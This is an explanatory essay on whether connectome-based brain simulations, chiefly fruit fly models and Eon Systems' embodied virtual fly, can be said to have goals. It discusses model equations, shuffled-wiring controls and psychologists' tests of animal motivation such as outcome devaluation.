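# How to evaluate the goals of a biologically detailed brain simulation

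## Brain simulations and what it means for one to have a goal

A brain simulation is a computer program that models an animal's nervous system from biological measurements. The most detailed ones model each neuron individually and start from a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the synapses, or contacts, through which they act on each other. Connectomes exist for a tiny worm and for the fruit fly, and neuroscientists have built working simulations from both. The company Eon Systems has also given a simulated fly brain a simulated body.

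If a simulated fly walks to a drop of virtual sugar and extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with, does it want the sugar? We know a chess program's goal without running an experiment because a programmer specified what counts as winning. When an artificial neural network has learned from reward, the engineers at least know which reward they used, even if the network learned something else from it. There is no such record for the fly model. Evolution shaped the wiring, and microscopists and their software traced it, so any goals the program has were copied in the tracing, and perhaps none were. The fly's walk to the sugar could come from something like hunger, from a reflex that steers toward the sweeter side, or from simulated legs that would have walked even without the brain connected to them.

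We could try to tell these possibilities apart by observing the fly's behaviour in altered surroundings, running the tests of motivation that psychologists use on animals, examining the wiring, or recording and stimulating the simulated neurons. If a person is ever simulated, we could also ask them questions.

Part of the interest in the goals of brain simulations comes from worries about AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions the hope that AI systems whose architecture mirrors the human brain's might be easier to align with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines a related hope, that emulated people could increase the amount of trusted human thinking available during a critical period. Both hopes assume that copying a brain also copies its values. Others doubt this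 of partial copies, which might keep the circuits for planning but lose the chemistry that makes food, safety or company matter. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, want functional tests to guide decisions about which details a copy can leave out. Both sides are extrapolating when they argue about people, since nobody has yet simulated a whole mammalian brain from its own wiring.

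### From a wiring diagram to a running model

A connectome does nothing by itself. It lists neurons and contacts, and a modeller has to add a rule for how a neuron responds to input, plus a strength and a sign for every connection. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the brain of an adult fruit fly, using the connectome from the FlyWire project. Their model has 127,400 neurons. Each follows about the simplest rule that produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. It is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. For neuron $i$:

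$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T_m},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $t$ is time and $v_i$ is the membrane potential, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage to which the cell returns when it receives no input, −52 millivolts (mV). $g_i$ is the input that the cell has recently received through its synapses, in mV. $T_m$ is the membrane's time constant, which sets how slowly the voltage responds to input. It equals the membrane's resistance times its capacitance, which is 20 milliseconds (ms) in the model. $\tau$ sets how fast the input fades and is 5 ms. When $v_i$ reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and its voltage drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms.

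Neurons affect one another through $g$. If neuron $j$ fires, then 1.8 ms later $g_i$ jumps by a weight

$$w_{j,i}=s_j\,n_{j,i}\,W_{\text{syn}}$$

where $n_{j,i}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the connectome, and $W_{\text{syn}}$ is the effect of one synapse, 0.275 mV. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Electron microscope images do not show the sign directly, so Shiu and colleagues took it from software predictions of which chemical transmitter each neuron releases. They counted neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

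The threshold is 7 mV above rest. A spike that arrives through $n$ synapses raises $g$ by $0.275n$ mV, but $g$ decays faster than the membrane voltage can respond. Solving the two equations shows that the voltage peaks about 9 ms later, above rest by roughly 16% of the jump in $g$. One spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses. With weaker connections, the effects of several spikes have to add up to reach the threshold.

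$W_{\text{syn}}$ was the only free parameter. The team chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second (100 Hz) would drive a certain feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum, and took everything else from the maps and earlier measurements. They did not train the model. It has no spontaneous activity, so every neuron stays at 0 Hz until an experimenter makes some sensory neurons fire. The experimenter then records what follows.

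The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps to extend the proboscis by lifting its largest segment. In the model, sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. They then activated 106 cell types from the feeding region one at a time, both in the model and in living flies, where they used optogenetics to make chosen neurons fire in response to light. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did in living flies. Of the other 95, 4 also lifted it. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons named Ir94e would suppress feeding, although earlier work had linked them to attraction to mild salt. In living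 flies they did suppress it, except when the sugar was strong, as the model had also predicted.

Antennal grooming was the more independent test, because the team had tuned $W_{\text{syn}}$ on feeding. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. From the wiring alone, one would probably expect both groups to excite it. In the model, only one group did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The likely reason is that the weaker group also activates three inhibitory neurons. When the team silenced those three in the model, the weaker group activated the grooming neuron. The team had not yet tested this silencing in flies.

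Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types in one screen don't move the proboscis. Always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87% on that screen, compared with the model's 95%. On the remaining predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and changing it by 30% in either direction lowered overall accuracy only to 85% or 88%.

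The model's failures cluster around features of the brain that it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, lifts the proboscis in real flies, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model failed to reproduce this because all its neurons start silent, so there is no ongoing inhibition to remove. It also failed to reproduce the effect of a cell type that seems to act through a neuropeptide, one of the slower chemical signals the model omits. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When glutamate is treated as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding.

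Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, explain that a map like FlyWire lacks the molecular detail that helps determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. Fitting a simulation to recorded activity does not determine these properties either, because many different settings produce the same activity. They want datasets that pair molecular images of tissue with measurements of how the same tissue responds to interventions, but none yet exist at the scale needed.

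Some modellers fill in the unknown values by choosing a task and adjusting the values until the model performs it. Kording and colleagues object that the values may not carry over to another task. The method creates a worse problem for anyone looking for goals, because the modeller has put an objective into the model, and finding it there later is little evidence about the animal.

### Simulation, emulation and degrees of fidelity

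"Brain simulation" here refers to all such models, but the field also uses the term more narrowly, in contrast to "emulation". The distinction goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues adopt, a simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal processes. An emulation matches the outputs because it also reproduces the internal causes, at a stated level of detail.

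A language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either recall the memory or report that it was gone. Similarly, a simulation in the narrow sense could pursue every goal an animal has been seen to pursue and still behave differently from the animal in the first situation that nobody recorded.

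Lifelike output is also poor evidence of which kind of model one has. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) joined a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, using an artificial network trained to translate between the two, and produced highly realistic fly walking.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on two sets of scales, one for outputs and one for internal workings. The output scales cover how complex the behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality appears, whether the model copes with situations unlike those it was built on, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they also list what a model needs to count as a "minimal brain emulation". The table puts that list beside the internal scales and shows where the fly model falls, based on its published description.

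| Dimension | Bottom of the scale | Minimum for an emulation | Top of the scale | Fly model of Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Accurate, synapse by synapse | Complete and verified | FlyWire connectome |
| Neurons included | Small circuit | Nearly the whole brain | Nearly the whole body | 127,400 |
| Cell types | One | Diverse | Diverse, possibly with non-neural cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
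| Neuron model | Undefined units | Point neurons, without internal geometry | Neurons with several compartments | Point neurons |
| Timescale | None | That of spikes | Microseconds | That of spikes |
| Plasticity (changing connections) | Fixed | Not on the list | Full growth and pruning | Fixed |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond) | None | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback | None |

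The fly model is a borderline case because it has only two classes of neuron and its neuron count is about 91% of a brain of 140,000, which passes the report's 90% threshold for "whole brain" but misses the website's 95%. The last two rows matter more for goals. A model could meet the minimum and still be unable to learn that a place has food, or to become hungry. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, written for general readers by Schons, the physician who led the project, sets a stricter standard. It says a "biologically faithful" emulation also needs changing connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body, and no existing model qualifies.

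### How far the models have got

As of late 2026, models still quickly become less complete or less detailed as brains get bigger. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and a 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces 136 of them in fine detail inside a body with 96 muscles, which crawls in zigzags along a chemical trail. The fly has its brain-wide model and improved maps, including one of the complete male brain, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes. For the larval zebrafish, which has roughly 100,000 neurons, researchers have trained programs to forecast the recorded activity of some 70,000 neurons in a single animal. A much simpler model, simZFish, steers a robot that holds its place in moving water. Researchers were still tracing a full zebrafish connectome in late 2025. Mouse models cover parts of the brain, such as 52,000 visual cortex neurons out of some 70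 million in the whole brain, with connections inferred from various measurements. At human scale, Schons describes a basic model that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. Its wiring cannot have come from a person's connectome, since the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford researchers plan to build a digital twin of the human brain and train it on data that they expect to spend five years collecting. A model fitted to data in that way may well turn out to be a simulation in the narrow sense. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), written for the Allen Institute, Muir expects that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation might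 come within our lifetime.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) attributes the limits of the small models to a shortage of experimental data rather than of computing power, and reports that nobody has recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution. So even for the worm and the fly, there is no complete recording of a working brain against which to check a model's activity, including any activity that might amount to a goal.

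### Three senses of "goal"

People who ask whether a simulated fly wants sugar may be asking about a behavioural goal, a represented goal or a drive, and a model could have one of these without the others. A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about even when circumstances change. A represented goal is an internal variable that specifies a target the system acts to match. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that changes how much an outcome is worth to the animal.

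A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a behavioural goal, because it keeps the room near 20 on both cool and freezing days. It also has a represented goal, the setting, because turning the dial changes the room's temperature. It has no drive, because no state of the device makes warmth worth more on some days than on others. Some heating cables have a behavioural goal but no represented one. They are made of a material that conducts less electricity as it warms, and they keep a pipe from freezing on both mild and bitter nights, though no part of them represents a target temperature. Someone who measured only the pipe's temperature could not tell such a cable from a heater with a thermostat.

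A fly can hold a straight course at an arbitrary angle to the sun, and it returns to that course when turned aside. Different flies keep different angles, so the angle is unlikely to be a fixed feature of the species' wiring, and each fly must store its own somewhere in its nervous system. That makes a represented goal likely, but a behavioural test can miss it. An observer who averaged over a hundred flies would see no preferred direction. If someone held a fly in place so that turning had no effect, the fly could not return to its course, though the internal target might well remain. This behaviour also doesn't show that the fly has a drive, because it may keep its course without any state that makes the course more or less worth keeping. If the fly holds its angle in ongoing neural activity, a simulation built only from a connectome traced from dead tissue will have the circuitry for keeping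 a course but will lack that fly's particular angle.

The role of drive is clear in a hungry rat, which runs to the corner where it has found food before. If it is put back after eating its fill, it stays where it is. It knows the way to the corner as well as before, but the food is now worth less to it. Hunger can also occur without any particular target, as in a rat that explores restlessly in a bare cage it has never seen.

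The model of Shiu and colleagues has little of what these definitions require. It has no body, so it brings about no outcome. It only shows a response, in which sugar activates MN9 and bitter taste suppresses it. Whether the model represents a goal is an open question. There is some reason to look for one, because an earlier model with similar neurons reproduced the dynamics of the ring-shaped circuit that tracks a fly's heading. However, a heading is the direction the fly is facing, which is not necessarily the direction it is trying to go.

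The model has no internal drives such as hunger or thirst. In living flies, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons immediately downstream, and thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. In the model, an experimenter sets the sensory neurons' firing rates by hand. The experimenter could imitate a starved fly by raising the sugar neurons' rate from 50 Hz to 100 Hz, but the hunger would only be a setting, and simulated eating would not lower it.

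## Watching a simulated animal behave

The obvious way to find out what an animal wants is to watch what it does, so a simulated brain needs a body. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly crossing a patch of sand. The fly stops to wipe dust from its antennae, then walks to some slices of banana and eats, while neurons flicker beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, credited the simulation's "91% behavior accuracy" to only four things: the graph of connections, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* quotes the cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross calling the simulation "a copy of a biological brain".

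The 91% figure matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which had no body. If Andregg took the figure from there, it doesn't measure how the virtual fly behaves. The list of four things also leaves out whatever moves the legs.

### What moves the Eon fly

Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems explained the system in more detail in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a loop with four steps.

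1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model of Shiu and colleagues computes the response.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from an insect's brain to the nerve cord that moves the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the proboscis motor neuron.
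4. Controllers in the body model turn these few signals into joint movements for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly touches, and the loop begins again.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, many of which activate others. About 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord then turn their signals into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. Its body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, and its walking controllers learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also explains why smooth walking is poor evidence about the brain, since the controllers would make the fly walk smoothly even if the simulated brain steered it badly.

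| Part of the system | Origin |
|---|---|
| Food, dust and taste cues in the arena | Eon's design |
| Which sensory neurons respond to sugar or dust | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How strongly they respond | Chosen by hand |
| Spread of activity through the brain | Connectome, with one strength value tuned on feeding |
| Visual activity | A separate trained model, with little effect on behaviour |
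| Which output neurons to read | Chosen by hand, guided by experiments |
| How far a given signal turns or speeds up the fly | Chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Trained by imitation |

Sources disagree about the training. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Eon's own account mentions only imitation and hand-set mappings. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had released the code for the brain but not for its link to the body, so outsiders could not check either account in March.

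### Where the food-seeking comes from

Eon calls foraging a "goal-directed behavior". To reach and eat the banana, the fly has to walk, turn the right way and start feeding. These three abilities have different origins.

The evidence that behavior comes from the fly's wiring is strongest for feeding, because of the shuffling test on MN9. But Shiu and colleagues ran that test without a simulated body, and the video adds little to that evidence.

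Turning is partly a matter of wiring. Eon says that taste input makes the fly turn and slow down near food. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the result to a Braitenberg vehicle, a toy that moves toward a signal because its sensors control its wheels. A simple one follows the rule

$$\omega = k\,(s_L - s_R)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed at which it turns left, $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the signals at its left and right sensors, and $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is positive, the toy approaches the source, and if $k$ is negative, it turns away. Nothing in the toy represents the source or makes it worth reaching. Eon's fly has a whole brain model between its sensors and its steering, so the connectome affects which way it turns. Still, Eon chose by hand how much a given amount of neural activity should turn it, which is part of what $k$ does in the toy.

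The origin of the walking is the least clear. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt, over about three days, to join Eon's released brain code to NeuroMechFly. The virtual fly seemed to set off because it sensed sugar, until the hobbyist realised that the code was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that makes flies walk forward. This is weak evidence about the video, since the rebuild was partial and Eon's post names oDN1 as the neuron for forward speed. But if the video's fly works the same way, it would have walked with no food in the arena. The hobbyist also tried to produce grooming by stimulating the antennae, but the legs flailed, probably because the program positioned the front legs incorrectly. Even so, the neural signal evidently doesn't contain the tidy movements in Eon's video.

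Eon lists most of these limits itself and adds that internal states such as hunger are largely missing. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a thought experiment in which a short script replaces the connectome. The script makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The essay also notes that the makers of NeuroMechFly had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome.

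I think the thought experiment undermines the video as evidence but doesn't show that the connectome contributes nothing. A scriptwriter has to know that sugar should trigger feeding and dust should trigger grooming, whereas in the brain model the wiring supplies those pairings. A randomly rewired brain would probably start the wrong movement or none. But a viewer can't tell whether a pairing came from a fly or a programmer.

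The arena makes this even harder. The Carboncopies Foundation suspects that it is "railroaded", meaning that there may be only one correct action at each moment. The fly never has food to eat and dust to clean at the same time, so we can't see which it would prefer.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted its "digital sphinx", which joins the worm brain to a fly body. The team had started the project in December 2025. They meant the combination to be absurd, since a fly's brain is about 500 times larger than a worm's, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

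The team built the brain from the worm's 302 neurons and set the strength and sign of each connection much as Shiu and colleagues had for the fly. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, so the team let each neuron's activity vary continuously. The fly body had 148 sensors reporting the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The team connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about a knee could arrive at a neuron that detects a smell in a worm. An artificial network called the decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

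In symbols, at each time step $t$,

$$u_t=P\tanh(s_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=F(h_t,u_t),\qquad a_t=D_\phi(m_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the list of normalised sensor readings, and $\tanh$ compresses each one into the range from −1 to 1. $P$ is the random table that mixes the 148 readings into 82 inputs $u_t$. $F$ is the worm model, $h_t$ is the activity of all its neurons, and $m_t$ is the activity of its motor neurons. $D_\phi$ is the decoder, with adjustable values $\phi$, and $a_t$ is the set of leg commands it produces. The team kept $P$ and $F$ fixed and trained only $\phi$, using reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the recorded joint movements of real flies.

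The sphinx walked with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination. Its neurons also showed strong rhythms, but these came from the sensors, because the stepping legs kept sending repetitive signals back into the worm's brain. An observer might have mistaken the rhythms for evidence of a walking circuit. The decoder probably needed little more from the worm than each leg's position in its step. Brunton's team thinks a randomly connected network could have worked equally well.

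This breaks the usual inference from lifelike behaviour to lifelike causes. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a model reproduces the causes of behaviour in the real brain, and let $E$ be the observation that its body walks realistically. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\text{not }R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}$$

Realistic walking favours $R$ only to the extent that it is more likely with the right brain than with a wrong one. If training produces realistic walking 99% of the time with the right brain and 90% of the time with a wrong one, seeing the body walk multiplies the odds on $R$ by only 1.1. In the sugar test of Shiu and colleagues, which involved no training, the real wiring activated MN9 every time and shuffled wiring did so once in 100 simulations. That result multiplies the odds on the real wiring over a shuffled one by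 about 100.

However, the sphinx differs from Eon's fly in two ways. It never chooses between walking, grooming and eating, and its decoder learned to walk using the worm's signals, while Eon's controllers only needed simple commands. The sphinx is good evidence that a realistic gait is little indication of what a brain is like, but weaker evidence about whether a wrong brain could also stop for sugar.

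### What happens with shuffled wiring

Three reviewers, whose comments the journal published with the paper in August 2026, liked the demonstration but found gaps in it. The first objected that Brunton's team had only asserted that a random network would work. The reviewer asked them to try one, shuffle the worm's connections, or replace the brain with some other simple system. The published version contains none of these comparisons. The reviewer also wanted some measure of how hard the task was, since a brain may need to do very little to copy a short stretch of movement.

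The other two reviewers wondered whether walking was too easy a case. Worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, so their wiring might contain something useful for rhythmic stepping, and the result would then be more meaningful than claimed. The sensors drove the rhythm, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A worm's brain might do much worse at navigating by sight or keeping track of a heading.

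Brunton's team knew the sphinx was nonsense because they had built it that way. The third reviewer also asked a harder question: if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, how could they have told from the trained model whether it meant anything? One reviewer tentatively suggested checking whether the solution uses only a few neurons, since the sphinx's used many. Carboncopies Foundation would compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. That would be a better test, but it needs recordings that mostly don't exist yet.

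Shuffling the wiring is easier, and Jin, Zhu and colleagues did it with a fly in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). They kept the FlyWire connections fixed and trained the parts around them, along with some adjustable values for each neuron. The network first learned to imitate an existing walking controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to a rewired connectome, in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. They also trained a completely random graph and an ordinary layered network. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the fly faced. The sharp turn was slightly more than one full rotation per second.

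| Network | Slow straight walk | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Connectome with all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired connectome, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random graph, all connections equal | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The real wiring helps, which the sphinx would not lead one to expect. But the headline comparison, 8.29 against 13.55 degrees, combines the effect of the wiring with the effect of synapse counts and signs, which only the real connectome kept. With all connections equal in both networks, the gap falls by about half, to 2.55 degrees. When Jin and colleagues also removed each neuron's adjustable values from the equal-connection version of the real connectome, its error rose to 13.23 degrees, almost the same as the rewired network's. The rewired fly still walked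 straight to within about 8 degrees, so someone watching a video of it might not notice anything wrong.

Better steering also doesn't show that the model works like a fly. Jin and colleagues compressed all the sensory information into 32 numbers and sent the same numbers to every sensory neuron, whether it came from an eye or a leg. They treated glutamate as excitatory, although Shiu and colleagues had found that this assumption stops bitter taste from suppressing feeding. The trained network still steered well. The researchers also supplied the goal. Of the 1,253 numbers the fly received at each step, 455 described the path it was supposed to follow, and training rewarded the network for following it.

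Developers also supplied the objectives in a wave of demonstrations in September 2026, after the release of a male fly connectome that includes the nerve cord. In one project, described in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), the connectome controls the shooting game Doom, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. If the player learned to avoid damage, the fly's wiring might explain how it learned, but the developer decided that damage should count as punishment. Another connectome appeared to play Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that its creator acknowledged the system had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. The system also made little use of the visual input. Its failure on other songs showed that hitting the blocks was not a behavioural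 goal.

### Controls for a claim about goals

If a simulated fly reaches sugar in 95 of 100 trials and its makers want to credit its wiring, they first need to know how often it would get there with shuffled wiring. It's best to preserve each neuron's number of connections, as Jin and colleagues did, because a cruder shuffle may silence the network or set off runaway activity. The makers should test each shuffled brain twice, first with the body's existing controllers and then with controllers retrained for that brain. It will probably fail the first test, but perhaps only because the existing controllers were adjusted to suit the original brain. If the fly reaches sugar just as often after retraining, its original wiring wasn't needed. The makers should also spend as much time hand-tuning the shuffled connectome as they spent on the real one.

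To find out how demanding the task is, the makers could replace the brain with a random signal generator, the three-line script from the LessWrong essay, or the worm. If the script also succeeds in 95 trials, they need a harder arena before they can learn anything about the connectome. They could also record the real connectome's output during one run, move the sugar, and play the recording back. If the body still finds the sugar, it is steering itself.

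The interface between brain and body can contain a goal of its own, particularly if its training rewarded reaching food. To prevent this, the makers should train the controllers in arenas without food, then freeze them so they can't adapt during the test. They should freeze the sensory side too, because tuning the response to sugar until the fly finds it would help produce the behavior being tested. Measuring the interface in real flies would be even better. Eon suggests recording from descending neurons to learn how their firing translates into movement. The male connectome could also help, since its nerve cord could do some of the work that trained controllers do now.

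Finally, the fly should face tasks that the interface can't solve without the brain. One is a choice between two sensible actions, such as eating or grooming when the fly is dusty and has found food. Another requires memory. The experimenter puts sugar on the fly's left, takes it away, waits five seconds and lets the fly move. If the controllers respond only to the brain's current output, and the experimenter has reset the fly's posture so that it isn't already leaning left, a left turn means that the brain model kept a trace of where the sugar was. The experimenter must also run this test with shuffled brains, since some random networks retain their inputs for a while. Eon's fly might well fail, because its brain model has fixed connections and inputs that fade within milliseconds. It could remember the sugar for five seconds only if activity kept circulating among the neurons.

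## Laboratory tests of animal motivation applied to a simulation

Suppose a simulated fly reaches sugar far more often than simulated flies with shuffled wiring, and remembers for five seconds where the sugar was. Its wiring evidently affects its behavior, but it may still turn left only because turning left has led to sugar before, regardless of what it gets there now. Psychologists have the same difficulty with rats. A rat that presses a lever and receives food may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing, and the behavior would look the same. To tell which, psychologists usually wait until the rat has learned to press, change how much it wants the food, and see whether it keeps pressing.

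### Making the reward unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for one group and the free food for a control group. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

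This procedure is called outcome devaluation. The control rats had been ill too, which rules out the explanation that illness makes rats press less in general. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The final test must be run without food, because a rat that got a disgusting pellet after pressing could immediately learn to stop. Without food, the rat can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings sugar pellets and that sugar pellets are now disgusting.

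Perez and Dickinson define an action as goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and on a desire for that outcome. This definition goes back to work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in the 1990s. Devaluation tests for the desire by removing it. To test for the belief, experimenters leave the food attractive but start giving it whether or not the animal acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals then act less, so they must have learned that their action affected whether they got food. A program could pass both tests without feeling anything, because "belief" and "desire" here mean only what the tests measure.

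In a habit, a cue triggers an action because the action earned rewards in the past, regardless of what the reward is worth now. A rat with a lever-pressing habit keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat. A reflex doesn't need a history of reward.

Whether a rat shows a goal or a habit depends heavily on its training. Before 1981, every attempt to show devaluation in lever-pressing rats had failed, and Perez and Dickinson blame the reward schedule. The earlier experimenters had used interval schedules, in which food becomes available again after some time, like nectar in a flower. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. If $B$ is the rate of pressing and $Y$ the rate at which food arrives, then

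$$Y_{\text{ratio}}=nB,\qquad Y_{\text{interval}}=\frac{B}{tB+a}$$

where $n$ is the chance of food per press, $t$ is the interval set by the schedule, and $a$ depends on how the animal spaces its presses. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule with $t$ = 1 minute and $a$ = 1, going from 10 to 20 presses a minute raises the food by only about 5%, so the rat has little chance to notice that its pressing matters. Dickinson and colleagues tested this in 1983 by giving the two groups the same chance of food per press, and in another comparison the same rate of food. Devaluation reduced pressing only after ratio training. But rats trained on interval schedules with two levers, each for a different food, did respond to devaluation. Dickinson had already concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending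 on the training.

Long training usually makes habits more likely. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever's appearance started each trial, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but not after six. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. Weak devaluation can also produce behavior that looks like a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses smokers who had just had a cigarette and kept working for more, perhaps because they knew they would want one later. If a simulated animal kept working for a devalued reward, the reason might be its training or a weak devaluation, so the experimenter would have to vary both before attributing a habit to its brain.

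### Effort, place and conflict

Devaluation shows whether an outcome matters to an animal, but not how much. To measure this, experimenters use a progressive ratio, which requires more presses for each successive reward until the animal gives up. If the first pellet requires one press and each further pellet requires two more than the last, the tenth requires 19. The most presses the animal will make for a single reward is its breakpoint. A rat with a higher breakpoint for sugar than for grain probably values sugar more.

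An animal's breakpoint, the point at which it stops working for a reward, can measure motivation in a simulation only if working tires the animal or keeps it from other things it would do. A virtual fly that never tires and has no other activity to turn to might keep pressing until the experimenter stops the program. A very high breakpoint could therefore mean that the fly is strongly motivated or that nothing in the simulation could make it stop. If the breakpoint reflects motivation, it should fall when the fly is full or when the experimenter dilutes the sugar.

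In a conditioned place preference test, which needs no lever, the experimenter gives the animal a reward in one of two compartments that look or feel different, and later lets it move freely between them with no reward in either. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (2018) describes a version for rats that lack salt. To take the test, a simulated animal has to tell the compartments apart and remember what happened in each. The usual measure is the time spent in each compartment, which can mislead because an animal that walks more slowly in one spends longer there even without preferring it.

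Other tests set two motives against each other. In *Drosophila Learn Opposing Components of a Compound Food Stimulus*, Das, Klappenbach and colleagues (2014) trained flies with odours and sugar that contained the insect repellent DEET. The flies formed a short-lived aversion to the odour, which required some of the same dopamine neurons as learning from electric shocks. An experimenter could vary the amounts of sugar and repellent to find the point at which one outweighs the other.

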